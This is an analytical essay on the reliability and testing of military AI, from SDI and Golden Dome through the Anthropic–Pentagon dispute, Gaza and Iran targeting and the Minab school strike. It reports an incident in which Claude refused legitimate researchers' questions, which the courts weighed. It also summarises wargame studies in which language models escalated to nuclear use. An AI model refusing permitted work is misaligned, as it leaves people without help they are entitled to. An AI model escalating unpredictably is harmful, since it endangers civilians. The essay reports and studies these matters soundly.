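Trump returned to Reagan's larger ambition in 2025. In January he ordered plans for a national shield that would include interceptors in orbit. In May he announced it as Golden Dome, priced it at about $175 billion and said it would finish the job Reagan had started. He also said it would be working before the end of his term, with a success rate close to 100 per cent. By promising near-perfection, he gave up the most defensible reply to critics in the 1980s, that an imperfect shield can still be useful, and left officials to rely largely on talent and research.

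Outside assessments were much less favourable. In May 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a layer designed to stop one or two missiles from a country like North Korea. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded that even a small attack with relatively simple missiles would remain very hard to stop reliably.

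Golden Dome's command software would have to connect sensors and weapons that different services bought at different times and will keep changing, the combination of size and constant change that Parnas described. For the orbiting layer, it would also have to work within the few minutes or less that a missile's engines burn. Some of the critics' practical objections have weakened because computers are far faster than in 1985 and launching satellites is much cheaper, but neither improvement lets anyone rehearse a defense against a full attack by Russia or China.

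### What Directive 3000.09 asks of testers

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons incorporates much of the critics' argument. Besides the rule on human judgment, it requires verification, validation and realistic operational tests. Developers must show that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. Changes to the system after testing, including those that result from machine learning, require further checks. Senior officials review many of the most autonomous designs before development and again before fielding, although the department can waive the review in urgent cases.

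None of the official replies of 1985–1988 made a realistic test a condition of use, as the directive does. SDI's defenders instead tried to show that the lack of a realistic trial did not matter much. The United States, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Goes to War*, cites such national measures as a reason to oppose a binding international ban, but the strength of that argument depends on the quality of the tests.

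Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who testified at the Geneva talks in April 2016, wrote in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that no reasonable testing procedure can be exhaustive, and that every correction or new feature may change a system's behaviour enough to require another round of tests. Suppose a weapon passes 200 trials, and its developers then correct a fault in how it recognises lorries in snow. The correction might alter how it classifies buses in sunshine, so the earlier passes become weaker evidence of how it will behave. Wallach thought that no armed force could afford to keep retesting systems that are continually improved.

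A system that keeps learning in the field is worse, because it may no longer be the system that passed its tests. Wallach considered it impossible to retest such a weapon properly and foolhardy to deploy one. This is a strong objection to learning during combat, but it does not apply to every machine-learned system, because developers can train a model, stop the learning and test the fixed version. They still have the older problem of retesting whenever they replace that version, and the enemy can change after the tests.

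Testing a weapon by itself also leaves out the people and machines around it. Wallach gave the example of a Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft, that landed safely in December 1999 and then veered off the runway into the desert, causing $5.3 million in damage. He attributed the accident to operators who misunderstood what the partly automatic system was trying to do. Engineers often respond to such accidents by automating more, which can make the system even harder for operators to predict. The two Patriot shootdowns of allied jets in 2003 had also shown that a weapon needs to be tested together with its crew.

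Wallach said that new methods of mathematical proof might help with systems that learn or plan, but that whether they would was an empirical question. He also distinguished weapons by the damage they could do. An unreliable machine gun and an unreliable nuclear missile may fail equally often, but the missile's expected harm is far greater. He therefore wanted an absolute ban on autonomous weapons that could launch nuclear warheads, and accepted exceptions for defences against unmanned missiles. This is more useful than one standard of proof for all weapons, though he acknowledged that the low-risk ones would still sometimes kill civilians.

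Testing a weapon also requires a pass mark. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that governments have not agreed on one for AI, and that AI companies and AI safety organisations have introduced looser standards of their own, which speed up military use at the expense of safety. They contrast this approach with that of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr thought that specialists should calculate a technology's risks and that elected institutions should decide which risks were acceptable. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable with the risks of everyday life.

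Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet the thresholds that already apply to other safety-critical and defence systems. They reject the average person's performance as the standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This conflicts with Arkin's argument that a robot need only do less harm than a soldier. Arkin's comparison is relevant to a government choosing between robots and soldiers, but a low average error rate can hide a fault that makes every copy fail together. Khlaaf and West partly recognise a difficulty with their own proposal, which is that a threshold applies to a definite use. Smith's refrigerator had a specification, though an incomplete one, but developers sell general-purpose models without specifying a use.

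The Pentagon meanwhile reduced its capacity for independent testing. In 1983, the year of Reagan's SDI speech, Congress had created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions and report to Congress and the secretary of defense. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

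This answer was also new, because SDI's defenders had promised more and better testing, whereas Hegseth argued in effect that the Pentagon had too much oversight of testing. The cut did not end testing, since the individual services still run tests, and some of the work may well have been redundant. But the office was still legally required to assess major weapons, with about half the staff, just as Golden Dome and new autonomous weapons were about to need more scrutiny.

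### Combat in Ukraine as a trial

The war in Ukraine has tested small drones much more realistically than SDI's engineers could have tested their system. Both sides use drones in huge numbers, jam each other's signals and change tactics. Some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a pilot has selected, so they may still hit it after jamming has cut the radio link. Programmers can also send corrections to the front, and Parnas thought military software became reliable mainly through such corrections in the field. A single failure may mean losing no more than the drone.

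Officials and manufacturers who cite success in combat are arguing from working precedent, as others did with the telephone network. Combat is a better precedent because an enemy is trying to make the system fail, but the evidence is still narrow. Steering towards a target that a pilot has chosen tests a drone's guidance, but gives little evidence of whether the drone could lawfully choose its own targets. Soldiers can count hits on tanks more easily than they can learn about civilians a machine mistook for soldiers. Each change to the software also makes the earlier record weaker evidence, as with Patriot in 1991.

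A weapon's record in Ukraine may not carry over to another enemy, either. Patriot crews lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft after years of training against ballistic missiles, and software developed against one army's vehicles and jammers could become similarly specialised. Using combat as the first serious test also puts people nearby at risk while the developers learn, which is one reason the directive requires tests before fielding. Learning from combat would be useless for a defence against a large nuclear attack, because nobody would have the chance to correct the system afterwards.

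### Anthropic's objection

In 2026 a similar dispute arose over software that nobody had designed as a weapon. Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, a machine-learned system that can write, analyse information and carry out tasks with other software. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. In July 2025, according to Klare, the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI. That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

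The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic then gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic objected to surveillance largely because of rights and outdated law. Its objection to autonomous weapons, which was mainly about reliability, is the one that resembles the arguments of the 1980s.

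On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them permanently. He supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

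Amodei's claim is therefore much weaker than Parnas's. Parnas argued that no foreseeable research would justify confidence in SDI, whereas Amodei described the limits of current models and expected research to help. Gubrud thought a purely technical objection would lead to restricting the weapons until they are good enough, and Amodei's position is closer to that. Amodei added that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained soldiers unless they had proper oversight and safeguards that do not yet exist. He cited none of the earlier critics, and a developer could easily have reached his conclusion by watching its own models make mistakes.

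The public statement contains no test results or failure rates. Amodei had told the department in a January email that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier that calls its product unfit for a lucrative use has some credibility, as CPSR's members did when they passed up military contracts. But Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect, and even if the company is sincere, an outsider would still need to know how often the model had failed and in what conditions.

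### The department's answer

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account in the district court's order that neither side disputes. He said that other suppliers had not raised these concerns and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. The department did not reply that Claude was reliable enough. Klare reports that senior officials also said unmanned weapons would always remain under human oversight.

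Neither answer fits the six reply types. The first was about authority. Officials argued that the law and the government should determine how the armed forces use a product. The principle is reasonable, and Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department, but a use that is lawful in general can still be unwise with a particular machine. The second answer, human oversight, would meet much of Anthropic's objection if the overseer had the time and information to intervene. It also makes the disagreement harder to explain, because a department that intended to keep people in control would apparently have lost little by promising not to use Claude without them. The department may have wanted to keep that option for later, or to establish that suppliers do not set its rules.

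The disputed restriction did not cover all the concerns of SDI's critics. During the negotiations, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked whether Anthropic would oppose Claude's use in shooting down missiles during a nuclear war, and Amodei reportedly said it would not. Suchman had made a comparable exception, but only for defences against missiles with known signatures.

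Hegseth had threatened at the February meeting to exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the exclusion. Michael gave the technical reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March, writing that AI models were acutely vulnerable to manipulation, that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two days later, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

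Anthropic had argued that the department should not let Claude control weapons because it might behave unpredictably in war. In the memorandum, the department made the same claim about Claude and gave it as a reason not to buy from Anthropic.

### Two courts

Anthropic brought two cases because the department had acted under two laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, did not apply to a company that had no intention of doing so.

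Her ruling considered Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department was running it. A deployed Claude model does not learn or change by itself, and an update means training a new model to replace it. This answered Michael's claim about drift, and it also means that Wallach's objection to retesting a weapon that learns in the field would not apply to this version of Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing it with a competitor's would not remove the general problem.

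The department and outside cloud companies test each new version of the model without Anthropic's supervision before the department uses it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with those of earlier models and of people. Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases. The tests are a form of simulation, the second of the old replies, and they may work well for summarising reports. Their value for choosing targets would depend on how well the prompts imitated a battle and an enemy trying to deceive the model. The judge did not have to assess that value, because the case was about the exclusion, not whether Claude was fit for a weapon.

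The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a different view of the second law. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers risks from "any person", a broader category than an adversary. The majority decided that the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards.

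The evidence for that risk concerned Claude's refusals. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on an incident at an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and accepted the department's fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. Judge Lin had described what seems to be the same incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to correct the problem. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

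A model that refuses whenever a target is doubtful will sometimes leave soldiers unprotected, but training it to refuse less often may lead it to attack more people by mistake. The department concentrated on the first danger and Anthropic on the second. Useful tests would have to measure both failures under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide how many refusals were worth accepting to prevent a wrongful attack. Neither court ruled on that tradeoff. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and gave the government considerable deference on national security.

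The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the exclusion under the first, while the appeals court's decision lets the department exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts under the second. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

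## 2010–2026: Faster targeting and less time to decide

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over a restriction on weapons that attack without a person's approval. Much of the military AI in use by then instead found and ranked targets, and people approved the attacks. Critics in the 1980s had worried that leaders would have only minutes to judge a warning. The newer worry is that officers have only seconds for each target, and that opposing machines might react to each other before any officer notices.

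### Flash crash and flash war

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Federal regulators later concluded that an automated program had been selling a very large batch of futures contracts in a nervous market. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. A safeguard at the exchange then automatically stopped trading in that contract for five seconds, and the price steadied when trading resumed.

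Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, built his "flash war" argument on such crashes. He argued in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that faster reactions are an advantage in battle, so each side has a reason to hand more decisions to machines. When the two sides' machines meet, they may escalate a clash before commanders understand it. He repeated the argument in a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, noting that people cannot intervene within milliseconds.

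Automated systems can start a fight even when they all work as designed. Suppose one navy programs its drone boats to move closer whenever a rival switches on a targeting radar, and the other programs its boats to switch on their radar whenever a rival moves closer. Each rule seems sensible to the people who wrote it. Together they form a loop that draws the boats closer, and if either navy has allowed its boats to fire at close range, the loop ends in shooting. Neither navy could find the problem by testing only its own boats.

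People were involved at each step of the loop of alerts that Borning feared, and they could slow it down. Scharre's stated model is the stock market. He also opens his book *Army of None* with Petrov's 1983 decision, so he drew on the Cold War's false alarms, but this is not evidence that he drew on the computer scientists who had studied them.

Scharre noted that regulators manage flash crashes with circuit breakers, which suspend trading when a price moves too fast, and that battlefields have none. An exchange can stop all trading at once because it sees every order and has authority over every trader. It can also cancel trades, as exchanges did after the 2010 crash, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed giving military AI its own circuit breakers. A government could program its weapons to stop after an unexpected exchange of fire,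 but if the enemy's weapons did not stop too, the pause would leave its forces exposed. An agreement between rivals would help, although neither could easily check the other's software.

The comparison also exaggerates the danger in one respect. A trading order takes effect almost instantly, but ships and missiles have to travel, and governments can withhold permission to fire. A flash war is therefore most plausible in computer networks, or where armed drones from both sides already operate close together. No known war has started this way. The mechanism is credible, but the argument doesn't establish how likely it is.

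### Twenty seconds

AI decision support is software that analyses military information and recommends what to do, leaving the decision to a person. The main American example, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a 2017 project to sort through drone footage. Maven was first publicly linked to particular strikes in February 2024, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. An official at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said the software had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says such systems could improve commanders' understanding of a battle but also carry significant risks.

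The idea behind these systems is older than the software. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, trace it through the sensors that American forces placed in the jungles of Laos, which the enemy easily fooled, and through AirLand Battle, the Army doctrine that Chapman criticised in CPSR's newsletter. The history of the armed forces' plans is therefore easier to trace than the history of the objections to them.

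Israel's war in Gaza made the speed of target approval a public issue. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The army said a system called the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. A former military leader quoted in The New Zealand Herald said the army's software could do a week's work in 30 minutes.

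A second system, Lavender, reportedly scored Palestinians on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people as targets, and then used a tracking system to strike them at home. One source, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The same investigation put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*.

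If those figures are right, a list of 1,000 names would contain about 100 mistakes. An officer could review the list in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds a name, but confirming that each person was male would catch almost none of the men wrongly listed. Spending ten minutes on each name would take the officer about four working weeks.

The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in its published reply to *The Guardian*, denying that it used AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians.

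None of the officers is named, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. The army's reply describes what the rules require but gives no review times or rejection rates. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the accounts partly agree, since in both the software processes the data first, and that the important question is what analysts do next. An army can require independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software scored people. Another Israeli officer, cited in The Conversation, said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

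Senior commanders may have been unable to compensate. According to The New Zealand Herald, several officers worried that reports to their superiors did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. Borning had much the same worry about fused displays.

### A review budget

The time available for each target depends on how many people share the work:

time per target = number of reviewers × working time of each ÷ number of targets

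The table applies this to three published rates. The Gaza rate is the average over the war's first 68 days. One American rate comes from *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), which cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The other comes from reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The numbers of reviewers are assumptions, as are the eight hours each reviewer spends solely on reviewing targets.

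| Campaign | Targets per day | One reviewer | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, October–December 2023 | about 324 | 89 s | 30 min | 2 h 28 min |
| Iran, average of first 38 days | about 342 | 84 s | 28 min | 2 h 20 min |
| Iran, first day | 1,000 | 29 s | 9.6 min | 48 min |

The budget is generous in some ways, because reviewers also have to consider targets they reject, and a careful system would have more than one person check each target. But planners can examine fixed targets long before a war begins.

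Even a single full-time reviewer would have had more than 80 seconds for each target struck in Gaza, so the number of strikes alone does not explain a 20-second review. If the officers' accounts are accurate, either they were handling far more names than the army attacked or their superiors did not require them to take longer, and both would be decisions about how to use the software.

The time available for each target depends on staffing as much as on the number of targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that a US Army corps using Maven could match, with about 20 people, the output of a targeting operation that used about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each group had to process 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, the 2,000 people could spend 16 hours of work on each target, and the 20 people could spend less than ten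 minutes. The software does much of the work that filled those hours, but some of the people it replaces might have noticed a mistake.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the fullest account of the causes, a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials.

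The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility seven years later.

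Klare reports that some officials initially told *The New York Times* in March that the cause of the school strike was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The compound was a fixed target, probably from a list that the armed forces had compiled over decades. Iranian business listings mentioned the school, so software that searched public sources might have saved it.

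Bloomberg's sources later said that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence of a software fault. The company has since reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

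Other sources told CNN that the targeting platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts can both be true if the software flagged old records but could not detect wrong ones. Staff who expected the software to catch errors might then have treated its warnings as routine.

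Reports also differ on what Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder repeats a claim that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school.

The original mistake was human and did not require AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American intelligence officers had relied on outdated maps and databases. But this history does not excuse the people who used the software in 2026. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures in targeting, and Lawfare argues that it spreads the effects of bad data with unprecedented speed. The evidence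 from Minab fits this explanation best. According to Bloomberg's sources, the order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and Maven cut work that had taken hours to minutes. The faster process gave people fewer chances to question an old error.

Defense Secretary Hegseth had also cut about 90 per cent of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the school, and no rule required it. If Central Command's one remaining specialist had tried to review the first day's 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, they would have had about 29 seconds for each.

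Kevin Baker also emphasises the pace in an essay excerpted by Longreads. The school was on Google Maps, but "Nobody searched", and he argues that nobody was going to at 1,000 decisions an hour. He draws on Suchman's 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* to explain how a target file can look complete because it leaves out whatever does not fit its categories. This is a documented link between Suchman, a founder of CPSR, and the debate about Iran, but it comes from her research on how people use plans and machines, not from CPSR's campaign against missile defence.

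### Nuclear command

Governments have found it easier to promise human control of nuclear weapons than of others. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the American defence policy act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

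Neither text would keep AI out of the warning system. A president could receive an AI system's assessment, have three minutes to consider it and personally give the order without breaking the promise between Biden and Xi. The 2022 American nuclear policy review went further by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it, though that person would still need a way to check the computer.

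In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states voted for it and fewer than ten against. The United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against it even though it was non-binding.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The most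 erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then gave language models the same task. Many of the models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to simulate how different leaders would act.

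In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily when it faced a deadline. Borning had feared the effect of time pressure on people, and in these games it also changed a model's choices.

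The models had only the information in the prompts, and nobody would die if they chose badly. Offering nuclear attack as a move may also make it seem more normal than it is. The results are therefore poor estimates of the risk in a real crisis, and the models Payne tested are no longer the latest. The results are better evidence against assuming that a machine will be calmer than a person. They also matter without full automation, because an officer with little time might ask a language model for advice.

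### The case for speed

Some threats leave no time for deliberation. The day after the strike on Minab, Iran attacked American bases in what an Army report called the most intense sustained aerial attack on US forces since the Second World War. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the report says that the defenders intercepted most of the incoming missiles and drones. They could hardly have done so if officers had debated each one. The commander of an Israeli army digital unit argues in Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* that giving everyone the same data lets soldiers respond to threats in seconds.

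One Iranian drone got past air defenses and killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. No alarm sounded, and the soldiers had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Because the radar never detected the drone, faster decisions would not have saved the soldiers, who needed better sensors and a stronger building.

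Defenders need speed because incoming missiles set their deadline, but that argument does not automatically apply to planned attacks. The United States chose when to strike Minab. A school had stood there for years, and it would still have been there if the decision had taken another day.

Supporters have a better argument when attacks are planned, because faster analysis can leave people more time to think. Suppose an analyst has an hour for each target and spends 50 minutes gathering information, which leaves ten to question it. If software gathers the information in five minutes, she has 55 minutes for questions. But if her commander then sends six times as many targets, she has ten minutes for each and can spend only five on questions, half as long as before. In Iran, commanders seem to have used much of the saved time to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein, speaking at the Council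 on Foreign Relations, used the word "scale" to describe what was new about that war.

An experiment could test both possibilities. Researchers could hide known errors, such as a school listed as a barracks, in a long queue of practice targets. Trained officers would review the queue at several speeds, some with the software and some without. If officers with the software caught more errors even at a wartime pace, the supporters would have a strong case. If they caught more only when the queue was slow, the number of targets would need a limit. The researchers would also have to count valid targets that officers wrongly rejected, since an officer could avoid approving any wrong targets by rejecting them all.

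Records from real operations would show which pace commanders choose. The most useful would cover the time spent on each review, the share of recommendations officers rejected, the warnings they dismissed, and civilian deaths per strike on similar kinds of target. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target, according to Asia Times. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its investigation.

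That investigation probably holds the best evidence available about Minab. In October, officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the November elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start until the Pentagon declared the investigation finished.

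## 2000–2026: Why AI safety rarely cited the earlier critics

Baker's essay on Minab drew on the work of a CPSR founder. Such links seem rare in AI safety, the research field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm, even though many of its arguments resemble those of the 1980s. One way to test this is to search the field's founding texts for four names. Two of them, Parnas and Borning, were among the critics. The other two, the sociologist Charles Perrow and the software-safety specialist Leveson, studied accidents in complex systems, so a writer could have encountered similar ideas through them.

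### Checking the references

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presented AI safety as a set of practical problems for machine-learning researchers. None of its 170 references is to Parnas, Borning, Perrow or Leveson. Its first author, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that Anthropic's models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

The omission is striking because the paper is about accidents. It defines an accident as a case in which a designer intended a system for some task but the system produced harmful and unexpected results, which is close to Smith's gap between intention and specification. It also compares machine learning with ordinary software, which comes with a "contract" about how it will behave. Most machine-learned systems are sure to perform well only if the data they receive in use match their training data, a condition that is hard to check and rarely holds.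 The paper cites three works from 2014 and 2015 for this comparison. Elsewhere it considers letting a system ask a person for help with unfamiliar data, but notes that there may be no time to ask, an obstacle Borning had described in 1987.

The index of *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, contains none of the four names either. This is weaker evidence, since an index may omit names that appear only in the endnotes. But Russell did know about the Strategic Computing Initiative, the programme that CPSR had opposed. One endnote describes it as part of the American response to Japan's work on expert systems and refers readers to a 2002 history of it.

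Two works cannot represent a whole field, but Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider survey of AI research and policy proposals. He found that the lessons of decades of work on software accidents "have yet to be absorbed". The obvious next bibliography to search is the one in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the book as a study of the risks that AI may pose to human civilisation.

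### Researchers who looked to accident research

Dietterich, who cited Scharre on the Navy's reforms after the Vincennes, based his 2018 note on a dispute about whether people can prevent accidents in complex systems. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops will eventually have a catastrophe. Partly in response, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that avoid accidents while running nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids. People in these "high-reliability organisations" investigate near misses, seek competing explanations and practise dealing with surprises, and any of them can halt operations.

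Dietterich concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot form a high-reliability organisation. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but the software raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91 per cent of all its alarms. Staff with enough time could check each alarm, but an officer using the same software in a body camera would not have that time when confronting someone who might be armed.

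This is close to the critics' argument about human judgment, and it offers a practical test of whether the people using a machine can cope with its errors. SDI would have done badly on this test because high-reliability organisations learn from near misses, and SDI's operators would have had few that resembled a full nuclear attack. Dietterich also wanted AI systems to watch their human teams for complacency or hubris and to halt operations when they detected it. This proposal is less convincing, because someone would then have to show that the monitor was reliable.

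Dobbe's chapter applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A lift whose motor often breaks down is still safe if its brakes always hold. A missile battery can reliably hit every aircraft its software labels as hostile and still be unsafe if the labels are wrong. Leveson's approach, called system safety, therefore starts with identifying hazards, the conditions a system should never be in, and then finding ways to keep the system out of them.

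According to this approach, whoever or whatever controls a process needs the ability to act, a way to observe the process, an accurate model of it and a goal that includes safety limits. Dobbe discusses a 2016 crash in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla while its "Autopilot" was on. The car could brake, but its vision system could not identify the lorry crossing its path. Federal investigators also found that the design allowed the driver to stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe recommends both preventing such inattention and either correcting the vision system or restricting it to situations where its errors cannot be dangerous.

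Dobbe criticises *Concrete Problems* for concentrating on the AI component. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), he and Deborah Raji compared three of the original paper's problems with real cases. His chapter uses their example of software that predicts crime. Even if developers remove a bias from the software's output, biased policing can still produce more arrests in heavily policed neighbourhoods, and those arrests may become training data for the next version.

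According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the chapter, another of the lessons is Leveson's view that the most serious safety problems arise "when nobody understands what the software should do". This lesson is closer to Parnas, who had said much the same about SDI. But Dobbe names Leveson as the source, and Dietterich's note cites neither Parnas nor Borning among its six references. In both cases, the documented influence is accident research, not CPSR.

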